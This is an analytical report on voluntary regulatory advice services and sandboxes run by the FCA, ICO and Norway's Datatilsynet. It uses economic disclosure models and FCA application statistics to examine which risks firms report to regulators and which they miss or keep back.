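# What regulators learn and miss when firms bring them their own questions

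## How voluntary advice services and sandboxes work

Financial regulators, data protection authorities and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) regulators run schemes that let firms ask questions about new products. Firms choose whether to take part and propose what to discuss. They learn how the regulator interprets the law, and some schemes also let them try a product on a small group of customers or work under a relaxed rule. The regulator gets an early look at technologies and business models that it might otherwise first meet through a complaint. But because firms set much of the agenda, a risk that a firm has overlooked or would rather hide may never come up.

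moneyGPS, an Australian company with a digital financial guidance product, wanted to enter the UK market. It took a question to Innovation Pathways, a service of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, a 2026 review of its work with innovators, the company asked how UK rules would treat its model and whether it needed permission to operate. The FCA gave it an informal view, and moneyGPS then refined the product, settled what it would offer in the UK and chose to enter through a partner. The company could have asked something else, for instance whether customers with heavy debts might misread its guidance. It could also have stayed away. Nothing in the FCA's account suggests that moneyGPS left anything out, but the conversation began from the question that the company had picked.

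Innovation Pathways is an advice service, or innovation hub, in which a regulator answers questions from firms, usually informally and without binding itself. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator lets selected firms test or develop a product under its guidance for a limited time, sometimes with relaxed rules. A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described activity. All of these are voluntary, because the firm decides whether to approach the regulator and proposes what to discuss.

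### An application to the FCA sandbox, step by step

The FCA started Project Innovate in 2014 to help firms with new products find their way through financial regulation. The following year the Government Office for Science recommended a sandbox, and the Treasury asked the FCA whether one was feasible. The FCA replied that November with *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which proposed a "safe space" where businesses could test ideas "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Firms at first entered in two groups a year but can now apply at any time. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* review, more than 95 other regulators have copied the model.

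Count Finance, which is developing an app for fully automated financial advice, used this sandbox to test the accuracy, reliability and compliance of its algorithm. Firms apply through an online form. In its guide to the form, the FCA asks them to describe the product, the regulatory difficulties they expect and the help they want. They must also supply a testing plan that covers the hypothesis, the results they expect and what they will compare them with, the number and type of customers, and a way to wind the test down early if necessary. Applicants must also summarise the key risks to consumers and to the business, with the safeguards against them, so the first list of risks the FCA sees is one the firm has drawn up.

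The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a product to fall within the regulator's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test and need the support. The FCA publishes the signs that count for and against an applicant. It counts in a firm's favour to have considered possible risks to consumers and how to address them, and against it if the product might harm consumers or help someone get round a regulatory duty. Applicants therefore have more reason to mention a risk they have solved than one they have not.

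The need criterion filters questions in a similar way. On its page for applicants, the FCA asks for "specific, relevant regulatory questions" and discourages requests for general guidance or endorsement. This keeps the regulator from becoming a free compliance consultant, but it also means that a firm must know roughly where its legal difficulty lies before it can get in.

The sandbox team's first check takes two to three weeks. Firms that fail it get no detailed feedback and have no right of appeal. A panel of senior FCA staff then considers the remaining applications for another 8 to 12 weeks and often asks for more information. In 2025 the FCA admitted 13% of sandbox applicants. A successful firm works for about four weeks with a case officer, its main contact at the FCA, to prepare the test and choose the regulatory tool it needs.

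For most start-ups that tool is restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. In the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a web guide for innovators, the regulator stresses that participants remain subject to regulation, and it describes several other tools:

- An informal steer gives the FCA's early view on a specific issue. The firm follows it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind.
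- Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret its rules in the context of the firm's test.
- A waiver or modification lifts or alters one of the FCA's own rules for the test. The FCA cannot waive national or international law.
- A "no enforcement action" letter is available where neither guidance nor a waiver will do. It lasts only as long as the test and leaves the firm liable to its customers.

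The FCA designed the letters in 2015 for activities that, as far as it could reasonably tell, did not breach its requirements or harm its objectives. It thought it should keep the right to close the trial. A firm that expected to break a rule would need a waiver instead.

The FCA writes restrictions into the firm's authorisation so that the firm cannot exceed the volumes in its agreed plan, and most tests involve few customers. In 2015 the FCA considered a single standard for protecting those customers, such as requiring every firm to show that it could compensate all losses, but it preferred to settle safeguards case by case, with the firm making the first proposal.

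When setting up a test, the regulator can go beyond what the firm has raised. The FCA reviews the firm's technology and cyber resilience, and it has imposed safeguards of its own. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or else lend 95% of its market value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those promises. In many tests of money transfers through digital currencies, the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing. For automated advice, it usually had a qualified adviser check the algorithm's output. A case officer who has watched several such tests may well ask the next firm about a risk it did not list.

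The case officer monitors the testing, which normally lasts around six months. Within three months of finishing, the firm submits a final report with its results and main lessons. This is a type of exit report, a document that records what a sandbox project examined and concluded. The FCA reviews the report, and the firm decides whether to launch. A firm with a restricted authorisation must apply to have the restrictions lifted. The FCA promises to keep firms' proposals confidential and to share nothing externally without consent unless the law requires it. It publishes the names of firms in the sandbox, but not of those that use Innovation Pathways.

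### The data protection versions

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, runs both an advice service and a sandbox. Its innovation advice service deals with data protection problems that are holding up a new product, service or business model. Its sandbox accepts organisations that are developing products that use personal data in the public interest, and gives each one its own plan. ICO staff advise participants on reducing risks and building data protection into the design.

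Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, visited England to study the ICO's example before setting up its own sandbox in 2020. Both authorities give participants guidance, but neither exempts them from any rule, as Paul and Åm (2025) point out in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, a study of the Norwegian scheme based on its documents and interviews with three officials. In Norway, participants also benefit from Datatilsynet's stated intention not to take corrective measures while they take part, although it cannot grant dispensation from the law. These terms are summarised in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. In effect, every participant has something close to a no-action letter for the three to six months that a project usually lasts.

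Norwegian applicants, like British ones, name their questions on a form. Datatilsynet then interviews every applicant, and an outside panel helps to judge the benefit to society. Once a project is accepted, the regulator and the applicant use their first meeting to decide which questions to pursue. An official told Paul and Åm that a question relevant to only one company calls for ordinary guidance, and that the point of a sandbox is "helping many by helping one". When the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wanted to use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, for example, the project mapped 15 typical administrative processes and picked three, considering their relevance to other public bodies. The regulator shapes the agenda more than the word "voluntary" might suggest, although it still works with the projects that apply.

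Three to five workshops usually follow. Datatilsynet is mainly responsible for writing the exit report and publishes it, whereas at the FCA the firm writes the final report. Applicants must accept this openness as a condition of entry. The advice is not binding. Officials described the sandbox to Paul and Åm as "not a compliance check", and participants must still obey the law, which Datatilsynet can enforce against them.

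AI schemes have grown from both models. In finance, the FCA launched AI Live Testing in December 2025. Firms deploy AI tools in live markets while the FCA and a technical partner, Advai, monitor the tools' performance, risks and effects on consumers, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks*. In data protection, Datatilsynet built its sandbox around AI and later widened it to digital projects in general. Denmark's data protection authority announced an AI sandbox in March 2024 that offers free guidance, initially on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Regulatory Sandbox for AI by Danish Data Protection Authority*. The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, by 2 August 2027 according to the recitals reprinted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning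 (EU) 2026/2487* (2026).

### What regulators want from the schemes

The FCA's stated purpose was competition that serves consumers. In 2015 it expected a sandbox to bring products to market sooner and perhaps more cheaply, make it easier for innovators to raise money, and let more ideas reach a trial. It cited medical technology research suggesting that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. It also wanted to build in consumer safeguards before products reached a mass market. The ICO likewise presents its services as a way to get privacy-respecting products to market faster while protecting the public's personal data.

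Regulators also hope to learn from these schemes. Regulatory learning is what a regulator gains from a scheme that it can use beyond the firm concerned, such as guidance, skills or proposals to change rules. In 2017 the FCA described its sandbox as an experiment for itself as well as for the firms, and said that what it saw there would inform its supervision and policymaking. It has since begun to steer the subject matter more. In 2026 it planned to test more firms in groups to collect comparable evidence on how its policy proposals work in practice, and it had started with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

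In the framework that Agenda Kaupang summarise, Datatilsynet wants its understanding of AI in practice to strengthen its guidance, casework, inspection methods and contributions to new rules. An official told Paul and Åm that the sandbox increases the authority's knowledge of how organisations process data and can help it with enforcement. So a project might teach an inspector what to look for in other organisations, even if nobody ever inspects the participant.

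None of these aims includes detecting wrongdoing. Under Norway's national AI strategy, a sandbox was meant to help the authorities spot potential risks early, but the purpose was to prepare guidance and clarify how the rules apply. The FCA counts it against an application if the product seems designed to circumvent regulation, which keeps some suspect products out of the sandbox and makes it a poor place to study them.

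### Risks that firms miss and risks that they keep back

Suppose an automated advice app gives poor recommendations to people with irregular incomes. The risk is unnoticed if nobody at the firm has checked, or if the engineers have seen the fault but regard it as a technical matter of no interest to a regulator. It is withheld if the managers know about the fault and choose not to mention it. If the risk is unnoticed, the firm may answer freely as soon as a case officer asks about irregular incomes. A firm that is withholding the risk may give an incomplete answer, and the case officer would then need other evidence, such as test data or complaints, to find the fault.

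In a regulator-initiated examination (an audit, inspection or investigation), the regulator decides whom to examine and what to ask. The same authority often conducts these examinations and also runs a voluntary advice service or sandbox. Paul and Åm report that Datatilsynet carried out 119 inspections in 2023, some of them brief written ones. Its sandbox takes about four projects a year.

Some procedures fall between the two. UK law requires an organisation to assess the impact of any planned use of personal data that is likely to result in high risk. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before launch, and the ICO typically replies in writing within eight weeks. This duty depends on what the organisation finds in its own assessment, so a risk it fails to notice would not trigger a consultation, although withholding a risk it had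 found would break the law.

A selection effect occurs when the way cases reach a regulator makes them differ from cases overall. The FCA warned in 2015 that if sandbox firms tested only on customers who had agreed to take part, cautious consumers would opt out and distort the results. Firms also choose whether to take part, so a selection effect can arise among them too.

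## What economic theory predicts firms will disclose

Economists have studied voluntary disclosure mostly in markets, where a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does. Similarly, a firm dealing with a regulator knows its product better than the regulator does, wants a favourable judgement, and can often choose what to mention. The best-known result is that, under certain conditions, firms reveal everything even though no rule obliges them to. Voluntary schemes fail to meet most of those conditions, and in later models that relax them, firms have several reasons to withhold information.

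### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold from 0 to 100 apples. The buyer cannot look inside. The seller may say as little as it likes on the label but may not lie. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. The buyer likewise takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and does best to state the true number, unless the box is empty, in which case it has nothing to gain from a label.

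Economists call this process unravelling, because those with the best results disclose first and the rest follow in turn. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an outsider will assume the silent students average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades too. That lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, so the students above 2.45 reveal theirs, and so on down to the bottom.

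Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing which facts to provide. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. In the version he worked through, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can show or conceal each one but cannot falsify any. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

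For this to work, the seller must know the product's quality and be able to prove it at no cost. The buyer must know that the seller knows, notice the silence, and pay less because of it. The last two conditions fail most clearly in a voluntary scheme. Grossman's buyer can see that the box has no label, but a regulator that runs an advice service sees only the firms that write to it, and a firm that never applies has not visibly refused to say anything. Most firms have no new product to discuss, so the regulator has little reason to think worse of one that stays away.

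Customers and investors are no better able to draw that conclusion. The FCA doesn't name the firms that use Innovation Pathways, and it rejects most sandbox applicants, so a firm's absence from the published list of participants could have many explanations. A firm that stays away from a sandbox loses only the benefits of taking part, unlike Grossman's silent seller, who loses money on every box.

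Unravelling is more likely once a firm has entered the process. If an applicant left the question about consumer risks blank, a case officer could assume the worst, as Milgrom's buyer would. But the officer has to know that something is missing, and an application with five well-handled risks looks complete whether the firm knows of five or six. Milgrom's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping that assumption by making the amount of information uncertain, but he did not pursue the idea.

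He did solve a related case, in which the buyer knows how many facts exist but has time to absorb only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as many as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A sandbox team with a few weeks to prepare each test also has limited time, and a firm could fill it with risks it has already solved. A regulator with no idea how many risks to expect would find it harder than the buyer does to allow for what was left out.

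Learning of a risk is harder still if the regulator has never thought of it. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist, some of whose customers do not realise that its product might have a bad effect. The larger that group, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect, because disclosure would alert people who were not worried. The firm discloses more when it can target the information so that unaware customers do not receive it. A confidential conversation with a regulator resembles that targeting, so confidentiality might encourage a firm to mention a risk that it would not print on the packaging. But the model is about customers, and a regulator that learns of a danger may warn them.

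There is also some doubt about how sceptical people are in practice. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling prediction in a simple laboratory game, according to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. Players disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their beliefs about the receivers. The receivers were not professional regulators, who have more practice at reading incomplete answers, but the experiment suggests that full disclosure is not automatic even in a setting built to produce it.

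### When the regulator cannot tell who knows

Company managers often have information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they would withhold it. One explanation is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has a forecast at all. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, and a manager who really has no news cannot prove it.

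The same reasoning applies to a regulator and a new product. Suppose that each product has a safety level between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (perfectly safe), and that every level is equally common, so the average is 0.5. A share p of firms know their product's level and can either prove it to the regulator or say nothing. These firms want the regulator to think their product is as safe as possible. The rest do not know their product's level, so they have nothing to report.

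The regulator cannot tell the two kinds of silent firm apart, so it gives all of them the same estimate, t, which is the average safety level of the silent group. A firm that knows its own level gains by disclosing it only if that level is above t, so t is also the cut-off below which informed firms stay silent.

To find t, take the two groups of silent firms in turn. The firms that know nothing make up a share 1 − p of all firms, and their average safety is 0.5. The firms that know and hide make up a share p·t, because a fraction t of the informed firms fall below the cut-off. Their levels run from 0 to t, so they average t/2. Weighting each group by its size gives the average for the silent group as a whole, which must equal t:

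t = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

When half of the firms know their safety level, t = 0.41. When 90% know, t falls to 0.24, and when all of them know, it is 0. The same calculation gives the number of firms that stay silent and how many of those are withholding what they know.

| Share of firms that know their safety (p) | Cut-off for silence (t) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
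|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | none |

If half of the firms know how safe their products are, a firm that has measured its product's safety at 0.1 can keep quiet and receive an estimate of 0.41. An ignorant firm, whose product averages 0.5, receives the same 0.41 because the regulator can't tell it from the firms that are hiding bad results. As more firms learn their own level, silence becomes more suspicious and a smaller proportion of informed firms benefit from it. But because there are more informed firms, those that hide their results remain about a fifth of all firms whether 50% or 90% know their level. The hidden products are also worse at 90%, averaging 0.12 instead of 0.21. Grossman's result returns in full only when every firm knows its level and the regulator knows that they all do.

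New products are at the unfavourable end of this scale. A firm testing an automated advice app may well not know how it treats people with irregular incomes, so a case officer has little reason to infer from the firm's silence that it is hiding a problem. A firm that does know of a problem can therefore stay silent without arousing much suspicion.

The model still assumes that the regulator marks down silent firms. If the regulator instead drew no conclusion from silence and gave every silent firm the overall average of 0.5, every informed firm with a product below 0.5 would keep quiet. That is half of all informed firms, whatever the value of p. With p at 0.9, 45% of all firms would be hiding something, compared with 22% when the regulator is suspicious. Even with p at 1, there would be no unravelling. Firms that never apply are in much this position, because the regulator does not think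 less of them for their absence. Models that include a sceptical audience therefore probably understate how much these firms keep back.

### Why a firm may prefer not to find out

In Dye's model, chance determines which firms are informed. In Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), firms choose whether to become informed. Each firm makes a different product and does not know how much harm it will do, but can pay for tests to find out, and the tests cost some firms more than others. Matthews and Postlewaite had already examined testing and disclosure with free tests in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984). Polinsky and Shavell mainly asked whether the law should force a firm that has tested its product to publish the result.

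The safety example illustrates their answer. Suppose that firms care only about the regulator's estimate and that the law requires them to report every test result. An untested firm receives an estimate of 0.5. A firm that tests might score 0.9 or 0.1, but its average score is also 0.5, so on average it gains nothing from paying for the test. If disclosure is instead voluntary and half of the firms are informed, an untested firm receives 0.41. A firm that scores 0.9 reports it, while a firm that scores 0.1 stays silent and also receives 0.41. Tested firms receive 0.59 on average, so testing raises a firm's expected estimate by about 0.17.

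In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, a firm also sets its price. A test therefore has some value to the firm even under mandatory disclosure, since knowing the harm lets it choose a better price. But the test is always worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can hide a bad result and because an untested firm suffers from the suspicion that it has hidden one. So more firms test when disclosure is voluntary. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so too few firms test.

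Mandatory disclosure gives customers everything that firms know, but firms know less because they run fewer tests. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and more published good news, but firms withhold the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can leave society better off, and they found no simple condition that determines which. Shavell (1994), in the earlier *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favoured mandatory disclosure because voluntary disclosure gave sellers in his model too strong an incentive to investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better.

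Whichever rule is better overall, the risk for a regulator is that firms won't run some tests at all. A sandbox combines the two rules. Applying is voluntary, but participants in the FCA's sandbox have to report their results, so the regulator is likely to learn whatever the test finds. On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, a cautious firm might run its most worrying tests privately and apply only if they go well. It might also propose a narrow test. The ICO's compulsory consultation gives firms a similar reason not to look closely for risks, because whether they must consult depends on what their own assessments find.

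Regulators could require the tests as well as the results, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to control testing perfectly should also make firms disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every test. American rules require bicycle makers to check that the brakes work for a rider of 150 pounds. They don't require makers to check the brakes for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they can pass every required test without measuring how toxic the smoke is.

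A firm that must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it has been, has less reason to hide the product's risks. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by concealing it. Where customers can take precautions, such as driving slowly in snow, the firm may even want to publish bad news so that there are fewer accidents to pay for. Liability for negligence does not have this effect, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing when accidents occur. The refunds the FCA demanded in its tests of digital currency transfers work a little like strict liability, because a firm that has promised to replace lost money has a direct interest in finding out how money might go missing.

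### Why asking can cost more than waiting

A firm that knows about a problem and could easily explain it may still stay silent because disclosure costs too much. Smith sets out a model from the early 1980s in which every firm is informed but disclosure has a fixed cost, such as the expense of verifying the information or the value of a secret that competitors would learn. In the safety example, a cost of 0.1 keeps every firm below 0.2 silent. The silent firms average 0.1, so a firm at 0.15 would spend 0.1 on disclosure to gain only 0.05. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses.

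Applying to a sandbox has costs of this kind, including the paperwork, the wait and, in Norway, the public exit report. But a fixed cost is the same whether a firm's product is clean or doubtful. Costs that rise with the firm's doubts matter more, and the closest parallel is with taxpayers.

An advance tax ruling lets a taxpayer ask the tax authority how it will treat a planned transaction and receive a binding answer before going ahead. Tax law is often ambiguous and disputes can be very expensive, so such rulings ought to be popular. By 2005, 28 of the 30 countries in a survey of OECD members offered them. Yet Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that American taxpayers seldom ask for one. Fees, lawyers and waiting time are part of the reason, but he did not think that they could explain it all, and he set out five strategic reasons for a taxpayer to keep quiet:

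- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audits around 1% of taxpayers. A request for a ruling guarantees that it will look at the transaction.
- Even an auditor who does come may miss the doubtful point. A request draws attention to it.
- Specialists in the national office write the rulings, whereas district offices carry out the audits and make more mistakes. Taxpayers like mistakes, because they can keep those in their favour and challenge the others.
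- The IRS publishes its rulings and has to treat similar taxpayers alike, so a generous answer to one may cost it revenue from many. It can be more relaxed in an audit that nobody else will read about.
- A taxpayer who has already completed the transaction can no longer abandon it and will fight an unfavourable decision. If the IRS does not want to go to court, it may give way.

Most of these reasons apply to advice services and sandboxes. Datatilsynet inspects few organisations, so one with a doubtful practice may well never be inspected, whereas applying to the sandbox would bring the practice to the regulator's attention. Datatilsynet also publishes its answers and chooses questions that will help many organisations, so it has reason to be careful about a lenient reading. The FCA's informal steers are confidential and not binding, so a generous one commits it to less than a published answer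 would. And a company that already has thousands of customers may hope that a regulator will hesitate to shut down a product it would have blocked before launch.

Givati also considered two reasons to ask for a ruling. One is that it protects the taxpayer from penalties, but he thought this a weak reason, since a taxpayer who adopts a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule runs little risk of a penalty. The other is that the taxpayer may have bargaining power. If the taxpayer can credibly threaten to drop the transaction, and the IRS would collect less tax from the alternative, the IRS may prefer to give a favourable answer. A foreign firm deciding whether to enter the UK has some of this leverage with the FCA, which wants more competition.

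The comparison with taxpayers does not hold for a firm that cannot lawfully trade without the regulator's permission. A taxpayer can complete a transaction and wait for an audit, but a start-up that needs a licence has to approach the FCA before it launches, and a sandbox is one way to do so. Givati's argument fits an established bank better, because the bank already has its licence and may be able to introduce a new algorithm without asking anyone. It also fits data protection, where most organisations need no permission to begin. Givati infers his explanation from how rarely taxpayers ask, without measuring how many of those who stayed away had something to hide. Some may have relied on a good tax adviser instead.

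### When reporting a violation pays

If a firm keeps quiet because it would lose more by speaking, the regulator can change what the firm stands to lose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, people who have broken a rule can report it and pay a fixed penalty, or say nothing and risk an examination that leads to a larger one. They report when the fixed penalty is no greater than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

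If the fine for a hidden violation is £1 million and the regulator examines one firm in ten, staying silent costs a firm £100,000 on average. The firm will own up if the penalty for doing so is £100,000 or less. If the regulator examines only one firm in a hundred, that penalty has to fall to £10,000.

Setting the lower penalty at exactly this level does not change the temptation to break the rule, since a violator expects to lose the same amount either way. The regulator saves money because it need not examine firms that have confessed. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because confessing spares them the uncertainty of waiting for an inspector. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best system with self-reporting is always better than the best one without it, if reports cost little to process.

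The arrangement works only if the regulator continues to examine firms that report nothing. If there were no chance of examination, firms that stayed silent would face no penalty, so any penalty for reporting, however small, would deter them from coming forward. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that actual penalty discounts for self-reporting were often too small, given how unlikely detection was. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations has provided a test of the idea.

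Datatilsynet's intention not to take corrective measures against participants looks generous by this standard, since it brings the immediate penalty close to zero. A participant may still keep something back, because disclosure can lead to other losses. A violator in Kaplow and Shavell's model has already had the benefit of the act and only has to pay the penalty, but a firm with a faulty product expects to go on selling it. If it tells the regulator about the fault, it may have to pay for repairs or withdraw the product, and it could lose customers when the exit report appears. A lower fine does not reduce these losses, which may be far larger than the fine, particularly for a small company with a single product. The conditional immunity from fines that the EU's AI Act gives sandbox participants has the same limit.

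### What follows for withheld and unnoticed risks

The models give similar predictions about withheld risks. Firms with the worst results keep quiet, and this is easiest where many other firms really don't know their risks. A regulator should therefore expect to hear about moderate risks, especially those that already have a remedy, and less about dangers that are expensive to fix and unlikely to come out. The FCA's admission criteria would strengthen this pattern because they reward applicants for risks they have addressed.

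Firms are nevertheless more forthcoming than the simplest models imply. Smith notes that managers often release bad news and cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models cannot account for how often managers forecast poor earnings. Managers may fear a lawsuit if the news emerges late, or want a reputation for candour that will help them later. Grossman deliberately excluded such considerations by assuming that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, because he wanted the strongest possible case for silence. A fintech company expects to deal with the FCA for years, and its managers know that a risk they conceal during a test may turn up later in complaints or an inspection. That gives them a reason to be frank, but it could also persuade them to bring the product with the fewest problems first and hold back a more troublesome one.

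The models explain less about unnoticed risks. In Dye's model, ignorance is a matter of luck, so the products of ignorant firms are no more dangerous than average. Polinsky and Shavell note in a footnote that this changes if firms that suspect a bad result are less inclined to test, because untested products are then worse than average. Unnoticed risks would then be concentrated in firms that had some reason to look and decided not to. A voluntary scheme that offered lighter penalties would not uncover these risks, because firms cannot disclose what they have avoided learning.

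Other firms' ignorance is more innocent. Kaplow and Shavell mention a company that knows it uses a chemical but not that the chemical is on a list of regulated toxic substances. A discount would not prompt it to report, but a question from an official might. None of these models includes a regulator who tells the firm something it did not know or asks about a danger seen in another company's product. Case officers do both, so the theory may well underrate what a sandbox can uncover.

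The models also leave out honest error. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that pays for a test learns exactly how much harm its product will do. Real tests can mislead, and the FCA has warned that cautious customers might decline to take part in them. A firm with a flawed test may report in good faith that its app is safe, and the regulator may believe it because the firm has been open.

The models also treat each firm as a single person who knows whatever any of its employees knows. In the automated advice example, the managers who filled in the application may never have heard of the fault that the engineers had seen. If so, nobody is hiding anything, and the penalties and rewards in these models would make little difference to what the managers wrote unless they talked to the engineers first.

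## What application records show about who comes and who is admitted

If the theory is right, firms with moderate or solved risks should come forward and firms with the worst results should stay away. Application records allow a partial check, since they show how many firms applied, what sort of firms they were and how many the regulator accepted. They reflect both the firms' decisions to apply and the regulator's decisions about whom to accept. They contain no information on the risks of firms that never applied.

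### Ten years of the FCA's sandbox

The fullest record is the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. Despite its title, it goes back to the first group of firms in 2016. The percentages below come from dividing one of its two columns by the other.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
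| Group 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Group 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Group 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Group 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Group 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Group 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Group 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After group 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| Total to the end of 2023 | 629 | 172 | 27% |
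| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The last three rows are financial years, and the first of them overlaps with 2023, so they cannot simply be added to the total.

Across the seven groups, the FCA accepted 166 of 501 applicants, or one in three. After it let firms apply at any time, it accepted only 6 of the 128 that applied by the end of 2023. Part of this fall may be due to how the figures were counted, because the FCA worked out some of them from published totals, its public list names a firm only once testing begins, and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision.

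Applications to the FCA's sandbox almost tripled between 2024/25 and 2025/26, but the number of firms it accepted fell from 16 to 14. *Theme 4*, a page of performance data on the FCA's innovation services, explains that the FCA gave priority to firms that were ready to test with real customers and could apply for authorisation within three months. The sandbox seems to have room for about 15 firms a year, so the acceptance rate depends heavily on how many apply. The rate's fall to 10% does not show that applicants had become riskier.

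The timing of applications also depends on the law. Payments and digital assets firms sent 41% of sandbox applications in 2025/26, and the FCA thinks some of them wanted help before a new licensing regime for cryptoassets opened in September 2026. A regulator that looked only at its sandbox might mistake a rush before a deadline for a change in the market.

Firms accepted into the FCA's sandbox do not always test their product. According to the FCA's anniversary review, 44% of accepted wholesale firms did. Among firms working on fund tokenisation, which uses digital tokens to represent shares in an investment fund, only 25% did. The FCA therefore has no test results from most of the firms it accepted in these two groups.

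### What the FCA turns away

The FCA most often refused applications because the firm did not need its support (59%) or the product was not genuinely innovative (58%), according to its page covering both the sandbox and Innovation Pathways. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of refused applications failed both tests. The FCA suggested that markets had changed, that new rules or guidance had appeared, and that some products had become established.

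The innovation test screens out products that many people already use. In *Innovation Insights*, the FCA lists business models it often rejects, including buy now, pay later credit, peer-to-peer lending, money transfers and personal finance apps that copy mature products. A fault in one of these may harm more people than a fault in something new, but the sandbox team is unlikely to come across it. The need test screens out firms that could manage alone, such as those that can find their answers in published guidance. The FCA directs many of these firms to its ordinary authorisation process or to a separate support service for applicants, so it still deals with them outside the sandbox.

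The FCA often rejects proposals for tokenised assets because the firm has not supplied a suitable testing plan or explained how consumers would benefit. This further filter may matter more for unnoticed risks, because a firm that cannot say what it would measure may well not have considered what could go wrong. Rejecting such firms protects customers from poorly planned tests, but it probably also means that the firms admitted are more careful, as a group, than all applicants.

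Up to the end of 2023, the FCA accepted 52% of general insurance applications across both services and 48% of those involving AI, but only 23% of those in consumer investments. Insurers submitted 92 applications, compared with 700 from consumer investment firms. In payments, 94% of applicants were new entrants and 6% were established companies.

The pattern continued in 2025, when 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or Innovation Pathways were start-ups with fewer than 10 employees and 90% were using the services for the first time. The FCA now wants more established firms to take part, particularly in wholesale markets and general insurance.

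The FCA can also learn something from the applications it refuses. Every applicant has to list the main risks to consumers, so in 2025/26 the FCA received these lists for 142 products, ten times as many as it accepted. The lists include only the risks that applicants chose to write down, but if the same risk appeared on 30 forms, the FCA would learn that it was common among applicants.

### Norway, the ICO and a joint advice service

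Datatilsynet received 25 applications in its first sandbox round, in January 2021, and 21, 11 and 6 in the next three. It admitted 13 of the 63 applicants. Agenda Kaupang reports that 41 applications came from the private sector and 22 from public bodies. Health was the largest field, with 19 applications, ahead of finance with 11. Public bodies made up a much larger share of applicants than in the FCA's schemes, probably because hospitals and welfare agencies handle a lot of personal data.

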